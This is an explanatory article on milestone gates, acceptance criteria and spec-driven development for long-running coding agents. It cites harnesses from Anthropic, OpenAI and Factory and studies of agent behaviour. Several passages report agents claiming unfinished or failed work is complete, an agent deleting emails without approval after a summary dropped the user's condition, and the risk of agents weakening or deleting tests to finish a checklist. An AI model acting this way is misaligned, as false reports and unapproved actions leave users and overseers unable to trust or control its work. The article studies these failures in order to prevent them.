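# Milestone gates with explicit acceptance criteria in long agent tasks

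## What a milestone gate is

A milestone gate is a check at the end of one part of a long task. The result determines whether the AI agent continues to the next part, repairs the part it just finished, or stops. An agent is a language model working in a loop. It reads the record of its work so far, calls a tool (to edit a file or run a test, for example), reads the output, and repeats. The harness is the program, prompts and files around the model that make this loop possible.

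OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a run of about 25 hours in which the company's coding agent, Codex, built a design tool from an empty repository and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Someone who checks the work only at the end has to review all of that code, and if the agent misread a requirement in the second hour, most of the code may depend on that mistake.

To see how a gate works on a much smaller job, suppose an agent has to add password reset to a web application. The person who requested it wrote three rules: a reset token (the secret code in the emailed link) works once, it expires after one hour, and a reset ends all existing sessions, so anyone already logged in has to log in again. The agent splits the work into token storage, the email request, and the page where the user sets a new password.

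### Why the end of the run is too late

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Every file an agent opens and every command it runs adds to that text. Performance suffers before the window is full, an effect that *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) and other recent papers call context rot. Harnesses therefore shorten the history early, which is called compaction. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes it, the agent pauses, a model writes a summary, the summary replaces the original history, and the agent resumes. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model then no longer receives anything the summary left out. The agent can recover it only by rereading it from a file, if a file contains it.

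Summaries lose some kinds of instructions more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions, and had a model judge whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. So "a token works once" would probably survive, but "do not touch the login code" might well be lost. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports much higher losses. No setting it tested kept more than 28.6% of side constraints (instructions that govern how a task should proceed) from natural coding sessions. In one case, the summary dropped the user's condition and the agent then deleted ten emails without approval. The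 two papers used different sessions and counted somewhat different things, but either loss rate is high enough to concern someone who gave an instruction only once, in the first message.

Errors also carry forward, since each part of the job builds on the code before it. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models chains of 5 to 15 dependent programming requests, each starting from the code the agent had left after the previous one. The models passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. Inherited errors probably do not account for all of that gap, because hard tasks produce consecutive failures anyway and most of the graders retest old behaviour along with the new. Zeng and colleagues have not yet run the later steps from correct code for comparison.

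Mistakes can also spread through the agent's own record of the work. An agent that has made a mistake sometimes repeats it until the run fails. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that roughly 20% to 48% of failures resemble this, depending on the benchmark, though judging whether a single step in such logs is correct is subjective.

Agents handle error messages fairly well. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, most configurations eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they lost details and skipped final steps when no error prompted them. An application throws no error when old sessions stay valid after a password reset, but a gate that checks for this produces one.

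Agents sometimes stop before the work is finished. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reports that an agent that joined a project late would see what earlier sessions had built and declare the job done. One cause of early stopping has become less common in newer models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to wrap up its work as it neared its context limit, and a developer at Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 had largely stopped doing this.

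Agents still claim success when they have failed. Zeng and colleagues tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and in 52% of failed steps the agent reported the step complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. Lack of time rarely explained the failures, since only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. Across all nine models, 57% of the steps that agents reported complete without reservation had failed, compared with 65% of all steps, so users could learn very little from such a report. The reports were more informative for Opus 5.5, which failed 26% of the steps it reported complete without reservation and 43% of its steps overall.

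Agents also claim to have finished incomplete work on tasks other than coding. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files. The agents left some files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the final answer either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents often stop with most of the task complete. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) calls this a "false finish" when the agent judges itself finished and exits with substantial time remaining.

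### The terms, and what a gate asks

The specification is the document that states what the requester wants. For the password reset it consists of the three rules. The plan is the ordered list of milestones and steps that somebody, often the agent itself, derives from the specification. It pays to keep them apart, because a plan may have to change when the work turns up a surprise, and the agent should not be able to change what the requester wants in the same edit. OpenAI kept them in separate files in its 25-hour run: one froze the goals, hard constraints and deliverables, the other listed the milestones. (Spec-driven development, in which a written specification guides the coding agent and comes before the code, takes its name from the first of these documents.)

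A milestone is a part of a long task that produces a result someone can check on its own. Token storage qualifies, unlike half of the reset page, because a test can create a token and try to use it before any email or web page exists. The gate is the check at the end of the milestone. An acceptance criterion is a written condition that must hold for a milestone or task to count as done. OpenAI's plan file gave each milestone acceptance criteria, commands to test them, and a rule that the agent must repair a failed validation before moving on. Some harnesses use an evaluator, which is an agent that judges another agent's work against acceptance criteria.

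Drift is a growing difference between what the agent is doing and what the specification asks for. It can happen without anything that looks like a bug. Suppose the agent, while building the email request, adds a "send again" button that, for simplicity, extends the old token by another hour. A user who presses it every fifty minutes has a token that never expires. The form still accepts an address, the email arrives and the link carries a valid token, which is all the plan required of this milestone.

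A gate can therefore ask three different questions:

- **Does the work run?** A build and the existing tests answer this. Token storage that never expires a token runs perfectly well.
- **Does it meet this milestone's criteria?** The agent or an evaluator tries each written condition and records the outcome.
- **Does it still serve the original specification?** Somebody has to open the specification and read it again, because the plan and the criteria may contain the same misreading as the code.

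The application with the "send again" button runs and meets the criteria for its milestone, but it still breaks the one-hour rule. Re-reading the specification at the gate puts the requester's own words back into the context window, even if they were altered or lost in summaries. How much drift this catches in practice has to be measured.

### A gate filled in

Suppose that the gate after the email request did not include a look at the specification, so the button got through. The agent has now finished the reset page and runs the last gate:

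| Criterion | Command or action | Expected result | Evidence | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The application builds and earlier features still work | Run the build and the full test suite | No build errors, no failed tests | Saved log: 212 tests passed, none failed | Pass | None |
| A token works once | Reset a password, then submit the same token with a different password | The application refuses the second attempt and keeps the first new password | Both responses; a login attempt with the second password fails | Pass | None |
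| A token expires after one hour | Submit one fresh token at 59 minutes and another at 61, using a test clock | The application accepts the first and refuses the second | Both responses with their times | Pass | None |
| A reset ends all existing sessions | Log in on a laptop and a phone, reset on the laptop, reload both | Both devices show the login page | The phone still shows the account page (screenshot) | Fail | End every session of the account, not only the current one |
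| The whole feature serves the specification | Re-read the specification and compare each rule with everything built so far | Nothing in the application contradicts a rule | "Send again" extends an old token past one hour | Fail | Issue a new token and cancel the old one |

The gate's overall verdict is "repair". The expiry test passed because it used tokens that nobody had renewed. After making both changes, the agent reruns the entire gate, since new session code can easily break a login test that passed earlier. A "pass" is only the agent's claim, so the evidence column provides a saved response or screenshot that a person or an evaluator can check.

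If the criterion on sessions had read "password reset is secure", the same code might well have passed. An agent could defend that verdict, and a reviewer who disagreed would have no specific requirement to cite. The testable version specifies a starting state, an action and a result that anyone can observe. Anthropic's early harness for building web applications had an agent write descriptions of more than 200 features this way before coding began. One of them, "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", included steps to follow in the browser and a field initially set to "passes: false".

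Matters of taste are harder to turn into explicit criteria, but it can partly be done. For grading web designs, the developer at Anthropic replaced "Is this design beautiful?" with "does this follow our principles for good design?" and wrote down the principles. For instance, using unmodified stock components counted as a failure of originality. Two graders could still disagree about a page, but they would be judging it by the same principles.

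Even a precise gate misses failures, either because no criterion covers them or because the check doesn't find them. For example, no condition in the table would stop the request form from telling a stranger which email addresses have accounts. The problem with the renewed token was covered by a criterion, but the expiry test missed it. Coverage is the share of all failures that violate at least one acceptance criterion, and detection is the share of those covered failures that the gate's check finds. Multiplying the two gives the share of all failures that the gate catches. With 80% coverage and 90% detection, the gate catches 72% of failures, and better tests alone could raise that to at most 80%.

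### Precedents in engineering and project management

Engineers had worked out most of these parts long before agents existed. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described how programmers at IBM inspected each other's designs and code at fixed checkpoints. He argued that each checkpoint needed defined exit criteria, because a checkpoint without them is "too negotiable to be useful for process control". In *Reviews and inspections*, he later recalled that a single development team could hold many different views about when a part was complete.

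Fagan's exit criteria required programmers to correct every error the inspection found. If they reworked more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again. He wanted errors fixed early because reworking them then was 10 to 100 times cheaper than in the last half of the process. He also measured how well the gate worked by dividing the number of errors an inspection found by the total number in the product beforehand. For one small program at the insurer Aetna, the result was 82%, or 38 of 46 errors per thousand lines. The ratio does not separate how much of the product was inspected from how well the inspection detected errors, and its total can include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. NASA still recommends peer reviews or inspections for all software components that affect safety or mission success.

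IBM later extended the idea from checkpoints to every task. The process architecture that Radice and colleagues published in 1985 requires explicit entry criteria, validation and exit criteria for each task, a scheme usually known as entry-task-validation-exit. Its contribution is the entry criteria. For example, work on the email request should not begin until token storage exists and has passed its own gate.

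In Robert Cooper's stage-gate model for managing new products, a gate is a decision about whether to continue at all. Managers can cancel a project at a gate even if its last stage went exactly to plan. The definition of done comes from Scrum, a way of organizing software teams. It is a common standard for every piece of work the team delivers, whereas acceptance criteria apply to a single item. The build-and-test condition in the password-reset gate is this kind of common standard and would appear at every gate.

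A single criterion can be written in given-when-then form, which Dan North and Chris Matts developed for acceptance tests in the 2000s. The rule about sessions would become "Given an account logged in on a laptop and a phone, when the user resets the password on the laptop, then both devices require the new password."

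## The case for fixing the target and checking every milestone

Fagan wanted written exit criteria because team members could disagree about whether a part was finished. An agent working alone has nobody to disagree with, so it can decide that a part is finished by a standard it chose after writing the code. Developers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to prevent this by fixing a definition of done at the start of a run and having the agent check its work against that definition at every stage.

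The password-reset job shows why the agent should write acceptance criteria before it starts work. Suppose it writes them after building the reset page. The requester asked for a reset to end all existing sessions, but the agent's code logs the user out only on the laptop where they changed the password and leaves their phone logged in. With that code in its context window, the agent could easily write "the user has to log in again after a reset", test it on the laptop and record a pass. If the agent had turned the requester's rule into a criterion before writing any code, the page would have failed.

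According to OpenAI's account of its 25-hour run, the developer froze the target for a similar reason, so that Codex would not "build something impressive but wrong". OpenAI credits the project's written files with having "prevented drift and kept a stable definition of 'done.'"

Memory is another reason to fix the definition early. A long job usually takes many agent sessions (unrelated to the login sessions in the example), each starting with an empty context window. Anthropic compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive remembering nothing of the shift before. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner, Artem Bredikhin, as saying that "every new context window is amnesia". If each session decides for itself what the finished product should do, the sessions can end up working toward different targets. A file that every session reads at the start gives them all the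 same target.

A fixed list also gives the harness a stopping condition. Many harnesses simply restart the agent until the job is complete, a technique the developer Geoffrey Huntley popularized in 2025 as Ralph Wiggum. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, by Prabaker and Wilson of Anthropic (2026), describes a plugin that sends the agent back to work whenever it tries to stop early. The loop ends after a maximum number of rounds or when the agent declares the task complete. Zeng and colleagues found that such declarations are often false. With a list of criteria, the harness can instead keep starting sessions until every item is finished.

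A person does not need to write the criteria. In Anthropic's harness, an agent writes all of them before any code exists that could influence them.

### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic published this harness in November 2025, after its engineers had run Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. The results were not production quality. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half written and undocumented. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. In later sessions, it often stopped too early, as the previous section described.

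The harness begins with an initializer agent, which runs only in the first session. Despite the name, it is the same model with the same tools and system prompt (the standing instructions that a harness gives a model). Only the opening request differs. Anthropic has it prepare four things for the sessions that follow:

- a list of features,
- a script that starts the application,
- a progress log,
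- a first commit in Git, a system that stores successive versions of the code so that anyone can return to an earlier one.

The start script has a modest purpose. Without it, each new session spent time working out how to run the application.

The initializer expanded the short request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, to keep coding agents from stopping early. An agent that opens a half-built chat application may see a page that looks finished, but it also has to read a list on which, say, 120 entries still fail. The list also makes it harder to attempt the whole application at once, because it divides the work before any coding agent starts.

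The agents in later sessions, which Anthropic calls coding agents, may edit the feature list only by changing the field that records whether a feature passes. Otherwise, an agent could complete the list by deleting a difficult entry or weakening its test steps. Anthropic therefore tells the agent in its prompt, in strong terms, that removing or editing tests is unacceptable because it could lead to missing or faulty features. The engineers also stored the list as JSON after finding that the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file.

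This makes improper edits less likely, but Prabaker and Wilson point out that the format does not prevent them. For a firmer rule, a developer could have the harness compare the list with the version in the first commit and reject any session that changed anything other than the pass fields.

In each session, a coding agent picks the most important feature that still fails and works only on that. Anthropic found this essential for stopping the agent from taking on too much. The agent must also leave the code clean enough to merge into the main version, with no major bugs and no unrelated mess for the next developer. It then commits the code with a descriptive message and updates the progress log, so the agent in the next session can read what happened instead of guessing, and can return to an earlier version if a change turns out badly.

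The agent began each session by checking that the existing application still worked. For the chat clone, it started the server, opened a new chat, sent a message and confirmed that a reply arrived. If an earlier session had left something broken, the agent repaired it before adding anything. Anthropic reasoned that starting a new feature on a broken application would probably make the problem worse. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that agents seldom passed a step after failing the one before.

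The test at the end of the session addresses a different failure, Claude's tendency to mark features complete without testing them properly. Claude would run unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, or send requests straight to the server, and miss that the feature did not work for someone using the website. Anthropic told it to test as a user would and gave it Puppeteer, a tool that lets a program operate a web browser. The agent may mark a feature as passing only after careful testing of this kind.

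In the password-reset job, one entry on the list would be "a reset ends all existing sessions", marked as failing. The coding agent reads the log, starts the application and confirms that an ordinary login still works. It then writes the code for this rule and runs the two-device test from the previous section, using two browsers. The entry stays marked as failing until that test succeeds.

Anthropic reports that browser testing improved performance dramatically, because the agent found bugs that it could not see by reading the code. It also reports that Claude could not see the browser's native alert boxes through Puppeteer, and that features relying on them tended to have more bugs. A better-worded criterion would not have helped, because the list already covered these failures but the check did not detect them.

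It is hard to say how much the harness achieved as a whole, because Anthropic describes what went wrong without it but gives no number of runs or success rates. The engineers also introduced the list, the log, the commits and the testing rules together, so the effect of fixed criteria cannot be separated from that of good notes. They attribute a large improvement in results only to browser testing, which would also work with criteria written later. They had optimized the harness for web applications and left its use in fields such as scientific research and financial modelling for future work.

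Anthropic was more reserved in later reports. In March 2026 it wrote that agents still tended to go off course over time on more complex tasks. Prabaker and Wilson point out that by spelling out hundreds of features at the start, the initializer could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. With a one-sentence request this seems almost unavoidable. The user of the chat clone asked for a copy of a website, and the initializer had to fill in most of the 200 features from its own idea of what such a website should do. The rule against editing then keeps its bad guesses in place along with the user's actual wishes. In Anthropic's next harness, the agents instead settled the detailed criteria shortly before each piece of work.

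### OpenAI's four files

The OpenAI developer started from a much fuller specification. In early 2026 they gave GPT-5.3-Codex, at its "Extra High" reasoning setting, full access to the repository and let it work without interruption. A design tool is a hard test because it combines a visual interface, a data model and many editing operations that can interfere with each other. The run used about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

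Four text files in the repository held the instructions and the state of the project:

| File | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt.md | Goals and non-goals; hard constraints on matters such as performance and platform; deliverables; a "done when" section with checks and a demonstration to run through | Fix the target |
| Plan.md | Milestones, each with acceptance criteria and validation commands; the rule for failed checks; notes on decisions; the intended architecture | Divide open-ended work into parts that Codex can finish and verify |
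| Implement.md | Orders to follow the plan, validate after each milestone, stay within scope and keep the documentation current | Tell Codex how to work |
| Documentation.md | Current status, decisions and the reasons for them, instructions for running the tool, known issues | Serve as shared memory and as a log for the developer |

Prompt.md is the specification. Its list of non-goals is useful because summaries often drop instructions about what to leave alone, and Codex can reread this file after any number of compactions. The decision notes in the plan also make up for lost context. If an agent chose one way of storing drawings in the third hour and the reason is no longer in its context window, it might switch to another in the ninth hour and later switch back. The notes are there to prevent this switching, which OpenAI calls oscillation.

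The developer kept each milestone small enough for Codex to complete in a single loop of planning, editing, testing and repairing. At the end of a milestone, Codex ran a linter to find suspicious or untidy code and a type checker to find mismatched kinds of data. It also ran the tests, built the application and tried its export function. Under the stop-and-fix rule, Codex had to repair any failure before beginning the next milestone. In one case OpenAI shows, the linter reported problems and Codex corrected them.

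The rule makes faults easier to locate. If every check passed at the end of milestone four and one fails at the end of milestone five, the cause is probably the code Codex has just written or how that code interacts with the rest. Without the rule, Codex could note the failure as a known issue and build several more features on the faulty code.

Stop-and-fix has a weakness when the criterion itself is wrong. As OpenAI describes it, the agent either passes the check or keeps repairing, so an impossible or mistaken condition could hold up a run for hours or lead the agent to write code that meets the condition but is useless. Letting the agent stop and ask a person would deal with this, but it would add an interruption.

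Most of the commands in OpenAI's example also check only whether the work runs, which is the easiest of a gate's three questions. Whether they also check the milestone's criteria depends on what the tests cover, and checking the work against the specification requires rereading Prompt.md. The developer wanted Codex to revisit the files repeatedly, but OpenAI does not report how often it reopened Prompt.md. Implement.md named the plan as the source of truth for day-to-day work. The developer had told Codex in the first prompt to generate that plan from the specification, so any requirement Codex misread then could have passed through every later gate.

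The finished tool let several people edit a drawing at once, comment on it, return to earlier versions and export the result as code. OpenAI calls it real and testable, but not perfect or production-ready. The account shows that an agent could follow this routine for a whole day, running checks after its milestones and repairing failures as it went.

OpenAI's demonstration cannot establish that the routine made the run succeed. One of the company's own developers carried it out, and OpenAI reports no second run in which the same model received only the specification. Such a run might have gone just as well. OpenAI partly credits the model, which it describes as better than earlier ones at planning, validating and repairing, and the standard Codex harness, which already enforces a "done when" routine. There may also have been less successful attempts, since companies have little reason to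 publish those. Without a count of the failed checks or an outside test of the finished tool, a reader cannot tell how many errors the gates caught or missed.

Comparisons that could settle the matter are rare. Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 code repositories and 57 publications on harnesses for coding agents for *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*. He cites one experiment that ran the same model through eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks. The worst harness completed 17 tasks (68%) and the best completed 22 (88%). He remarks that this is about the only thing anyone has properly measured. Some of the gap could be luck, since the best and worst of eight equally good harnesses would still differ a little. The experiment gives some reason to think that the program around a model matters, but it compared whole harnesses, so it can't show how much milestone gates contribute.

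### Factory's Missions

Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, uses the same approach in Missions, its mode for large projects. Before any building starts, Droid questions the user, raises objections and revises the plan until it is solid. The plan covers the features, their order, the milestones and how the work will be validated. This lets the user correct a bad guess before it becomes part of the target, which the one-sentence request in Anthropic's example did not allow.

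At the end of each milestone, separate validation workers test the result by using the running application. Factory advises users to provide a single command that starts the application with all its services, write its logs to files that Droid can read, and give Droid a way to operate the application as a person would. Anthropic's start script and browser tool did much the same job. An agent cannot check a criterion such as "the phone shows the login page" if it can't open the page.

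According to *Mental model*, a lesson from an unofficial online course on Missions, the agent in charge writes a "validation contract" before it lists the features, and the system itself adds scrutiny and user-testing validators at the end of each milestone. Factory's own guidance does not use the term "validation contract" or specify this order, so that detail remains unconfirmed.

If the lesson is right, the order makes sense. A planner who starts with features for the password reset would probably list token storage, the email request and the reset page, then write criteria for each. None of these features involves the user's other devices, so the planner could easily miss writing a criterion for the rule about existing sessions. A planner who starts with the requester's three rules has to write a criterion for each, and would then notice that none of the planned features ends a session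 on another device.

Factory claims that a well-scoped plan with clear milestones gives "dramatically better results" than starting on a vague goal. It offers no figures for this, and a clear goal would help an agent with or without gates. Factory is more concrete about the number of worker runs, which it estimates as roughly the number of features plus twice the number of milestones, because each milestone needs two validation runs if everything passes the first time. A project with 20 features would need about 22 runs with a single milestone at the end, about 28 with four milestones, and about 60 with a milestone after every feature. Factory describes its estimate as a floor, since failed validations lead to repairs and further runs.

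By comparison, a harness of this kind takes little work to build. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can put together a working long-running agent in an evening, with a short script and a JSON file. The burden comes from running the checks, which is why even Factory does not recommend as many gates as possible. It considers one milestone enough for most small projects and lets users turn validation off where a project does not need it. For longer projects it recommends more frequent milestones, saying they can prevent drift and avoid substantial rework later.

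## Spec-driven development and approval before code is written

Like Anthropic's feature list, spec-driven development defines what to build before any code exists, but a person reads and corrects that definition before coding starts. The first milestones therefore produce documents instead of software. At each gate, a person decides whether the document describes what they want.

Spec-driven development is new and has spread fast. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues searched GitHub in July 2026 and found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public repositories. Developers had added 92% of the files that year, though nearly a fifth of the repositories came from a single account that generates apps automatically. Programmers used to skip specifications often because they took so long to write, but an agent can draft one in minutes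 and work from ordinary prose.

### The stages of Spec Kit and Kiro

Spec Kit is a free toolkit that GitHub released in September 2025 for use with coding agents from several companies. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the developer first briefly describes what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a specification of who will use the software, how they will use it, and what counts as success. Technical choices come in the second stage, when the developer names the architecture and constraints they want and the agent writes a technical plan. Finally, before writing any code, the agent splits the work into tasks that it can implement and test in isolation. GitHub's example of a good task is "create a user registration endpoint that validates email format" rather than "build authentication".

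Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar sequence with three documents. In both tools the agent writes the documents and the developer approves them:

| Stage | What the agent produces | What the developer checks before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit: specify | Specification of users, behaviour and success | Whether it captures what they want to build, and which cases it omits |
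| Spec Kit: plan | Architecture, technologies, constraints | Whether it allows for real constraints, such as older systems |
| Spec Kit: tasks | Small tasks, each testable alone | Whether the tasks cover the specification and the plan |
| Spec Kit: implement | Code, task by task | Whether each change solves the problem its task describes |
| Kiro: requirements | User stories with acceptance criteria | Whether this is the behaviour they want |
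| Kiro: design | Components, data models, error handling, testing strategy | Whether the approach is sound and feasible |
| Kiro: tasks | List of separate tasks with expected outcomes | Whether the list is ready for the agent to carry out |

GitHub tells developers using its Spec Kit tool to fully validate each stage before starting the next, but the tool does little to enforce this. Agarwal and colleagues compared the documentation of five tools and found that Spec Kit users run each step themselves, so typing the next command in effect approves the previous document, even if the developer has not read it. Kiro prompts for approval between phases, while OpenSpec, another widely used tool, does not require approval.

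GitHub's *Spec Kit* also has optional commands that help with the checking. Its documentation recommends running "clarify" before planning, to settle points the specification leaves open. After the agent has written the tasks, "analyze" compares the documents with one another. For the password reset, it could reveal that no task ends sessions on the user's other devices. It would help much less if the requester had forgotten to ask for that, since all the documents would then agree. According to Microsoft's *Engineering the Frontier Firm*, the company's IT organisation uses Spec Kit in six regular stages, which include clarifying ambiguities and comparing requirements with plans.

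### From a requirement to a test

Kiro writes acceptance criteria in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which Mavin and colleagues published in 2009. Kiro's *Feature Specs* gives the pattern as "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". Applied to the one-hour rule for reset tokens, it could lead to the following:

- **Requirement:** WHEN a user submits a reset token more than one hour after the system issued it, THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse the token.
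- **Task:** Store an expiry time with each token, one hour after issue, and check it when a user submits the token.
- **Test:** Issue a token, move the test clock forward 61 minutes, submit the token and expect a refusal.

Like given-when-then, the pattern requires the author to name an event and an observable response. But each step from requirement to test loses part of the requirement. Code with the "send again" button described earlier would pass this test, although it breaks the requirement.

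Property-based testing can recover some of what is lost. A program generates many examples instead of one and checks that a rule holds in all of them. It could generate random sequences of requesting a token, pressing "send again", waiting and submitting, and check that no token ever works more than an hour after its issue. Some of those sequences would expose the problem with the "send again" button. Marc Brooker of Amazon's cloud division discussed this use of specifications on SE Radio. Kiro can derive tests from requirements, but developers don't have to use them.

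### How long the specification keeps its authority

Once the code exists, a team has to decide what to do with the specification. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, found that people used the term "spec-driven development" for three different arrangements. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, calls them:

- **Spec-first:** someone writes the specification before the code and uses it for the task at hand. The team may then drop it.
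- **Spec-anchored:** the team keeps the specification and updates it whenever the behaviour of the software changes.
- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the specification, and a tool generates the code from it.

Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, recommends the first for prototypes and one-off features and the second for most production software. He considers the third practical only where engineers already trust the code generator. Carmakers, for example, design control systems as models in Simulink and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. The startup Tessl is trying to do the same for general software with language models. Files generated by an early version began with an instruction not to edit them.

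Piskala writes that spec-as-source eliminates drift by design, but this depends on the generator. When Böckeler had Tessl generate code several times from the same specification, the results differed, and she had to make the specification more and more specific to get repeatable code. She had worked on projects that generated code from formal models, an approach that never caught on for business software because it was rigid and laborious. She fears that spec-as-source could combine that rigidity with the unpredictability of language models.

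For a single long run, a spec-first document is enough, as long as it stays in force until the last gate. The stronger arrangements matter when another agent opens the file months later and needs to know whether its rules still apply. Some tools have been vague about which arrangement they use. GitHub described Spec Kit's specifications as living documents, but the toolkit created a new repository branch for each one, so Böckeler concluded that it was only spec-first. Spec Kit's documentation first addressed the choice in June 2026 and now leaves it to the team.

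### What people do with their specifications

Most accounts of spec-driven development come from people who sell or promote tools for it. Agarwal and colleagues studied how it works in practice. They analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had released their own tool. They also examined 266 repositories from their collection, each with at least ten GitHub stars and ten recorded changes to specifications, which excluded most homework and abandoned experiments. A language model classified a sample of 1,000 specifications from these projects and had to quote evidence for every label.

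The approvals were weaker than the tools' instructions suggest. Seven of the 21 interviewees read specifications in full, seven read them partially, and five left the review mainly to other agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed each specification together. Ten of the 21 approved the specification and then let agents implement it with little supervision. Another seven approved every phase, sometimes after only skimming the document.

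The repositories also contain little evidence that a second person read the specifications. Of the specification files, 98.3% had only one author each, and bots posted 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. Colleagues may have discussed the specifications in meetings or chats. But if one agent drafts the specification, the code and the tests, and a person only skims the specification, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three.

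Interviewees seem to have had less trouble with verification when a person controlled the criteria. Two of the eleven who had people set or check the acceptance criteria or the tests described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. These are small numbers of self-selected volunteers, and Agarwal and colleagues say they can't show that the practice prevented defects. Still, the difference suggests that a person with limited time should look at the criteria and tests first.

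Specifications also contained much more technical detail than the tools' makers intended. OpenSpec and Spec Kit both tell users to keep implementation out of the specification, but 77.6% of specifications in the sample included some. Three quarters of those named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. Interviewees said an agent can't guess how a company's internal systems work, and some added detail wherever they expected the agent to do badly.

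Agarwal and colleagues argue that such detail makes a specification go out of date sooner. If the password-reset specification names "endSession" as the function to call, it becomes wrong as soon as someone renames that function, even though a reset should still end every session. The argument is reasonable, but they did not measure how quickly specifications went out of date. Most files (81.5%) had only one recorded change, which could mean that they were neglected or that nothing needed changing. The recorded history may also have been incomplete, because OpenSpec moves files when a change is complete and the researchers' data did not follow moved files.

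They distinguish this kind of decay from drift during implementation. Suppose a specification sets a session limit of 30 minutes and the code allows 60. The mismatch is drift if the agent departed from the specification, and decay if the team later decided on 60 and never updated the document. A check can find the mismatch in either case, but a person has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong.

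Interviewees described running such checks mainly when a change was complete. OpenSpec, for example, has a command that compares the new code with the specification for that change. Interviewees who wanted to know whether the code still met older specifications had to build their own checks, which were costly, and unreliable when agents ran them. One interviewee's verification command worked about half the time.

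This is a serious omission for a long job, because later milestones can break earlier rules. Suppose two weeks after the password reset feature is finished, an agent adds a "remember this device" option that keeps a phone logged in through a reset. The new feature could meet its own specification and pass its own tests. Only someone who compared it with the older document, or kept and reran the two-device test, would find the problem.

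### Böckeler's trials of the tools

Böckeler tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025. Her trials were short and the tools have changed since, but she raised several problems that their makers still have to deal with.

She doubted that one workflow could suit jobs of every size. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She also tried to build a medium-sized feature with Spec Kit but never finished. She thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running the tool and reviewing its output. Kiro has since added a separate workflow for bugs and a "Quick Spec" that, according to its documentation, generates all three documents in one pass "without approval gates". Skipping the approvals is probably reasonable for a small fix.

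She found Spec Kit's files tiring to read because they repeated each other and the existing code, and she wrote that she would rather review code than all that Markdown. GitHub had conceded at the launch that reading walls of text can be tedious. Agarwal and colleagues give the best reply, which is that a reviewer need not give every part equal attention. The problem statement, main decisions and acceptance criteria express what the requester wants, while much of the rest is background for the agent. A reviewer of the password reset could read the three rules closely and skim the description of the email template. Engineers at Microsoft found that smaller specifications also help.

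More worryingly, agents did not always follow documents Böckeler had reviewed. Spec Kit had researched the existing code and described its classes, but the agent mistook the descriptions for a new specification and generated the classes again. She wondered whether all the files and checklists gave users a false sense of control. Eight of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed also reported that agents departed from specifications.

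Defenders of approval can answer that it was never meant to guarantee that the agent follows the specification. GitHub has the developer review each small change after the agent makes it, and a reviewer might well notice a duplicate class that tests might miss, since duplicated code can run correctly. This answer is persuasive only for teams that do the later review, and the ten interviewees who let agents work alone after approving the specification relied mostly on tests and reviewer agents.

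Böckeler also found it hard to tell when to describe behaviour and when to add technical detail, and she doubts that programmers have ever been good at separating the two. Kiro now lets developers start with the technical design and derive the requirements from it, for instance when a system must meet strict limits on response time. The requirements are then more likely to be feasible, but because they are based on the design, the person approving them has to check that the result is still what they want.

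Finally, she asked who was supposed to write the user stories, since the tools seemed to assume that developers would do product managers' work. Microsoft's answer is to have product managers own the specification, but its enthusiastic account includes no measurements. Agarwal and colleagues found that understanding between roles improved in a few organisations where specifications passed from one role to another, while teams made up only of developers saw modest benefits or none.

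### Is it waterfall again?

In the waterfall method, a team completes the requirements, then the design, then the code, and tests the result at the end. Its critics object that users see working software only when mistakes in the requirements have become expensive to correct. Spec Kit's stages follow much the same order, and Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether the toolkit is a "radical idea or reinvented waterfall". Böckeler similarly argues that developers have kept control of software best by working in small, iterative steps, and that a large specification at the start works against this.

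Some vendors accept the comparison with waterfall development. Atlassian's *Spec-Driven Development with Rovo Dev* argues that, as in waterfall, the earlier a team stops an error from spreading, the better the outcome. Fagan gave the same reason for inspecting designs before coding begins. This justifies careful review, but it doesn't address the complaint that people discover some requirements only by using the software.

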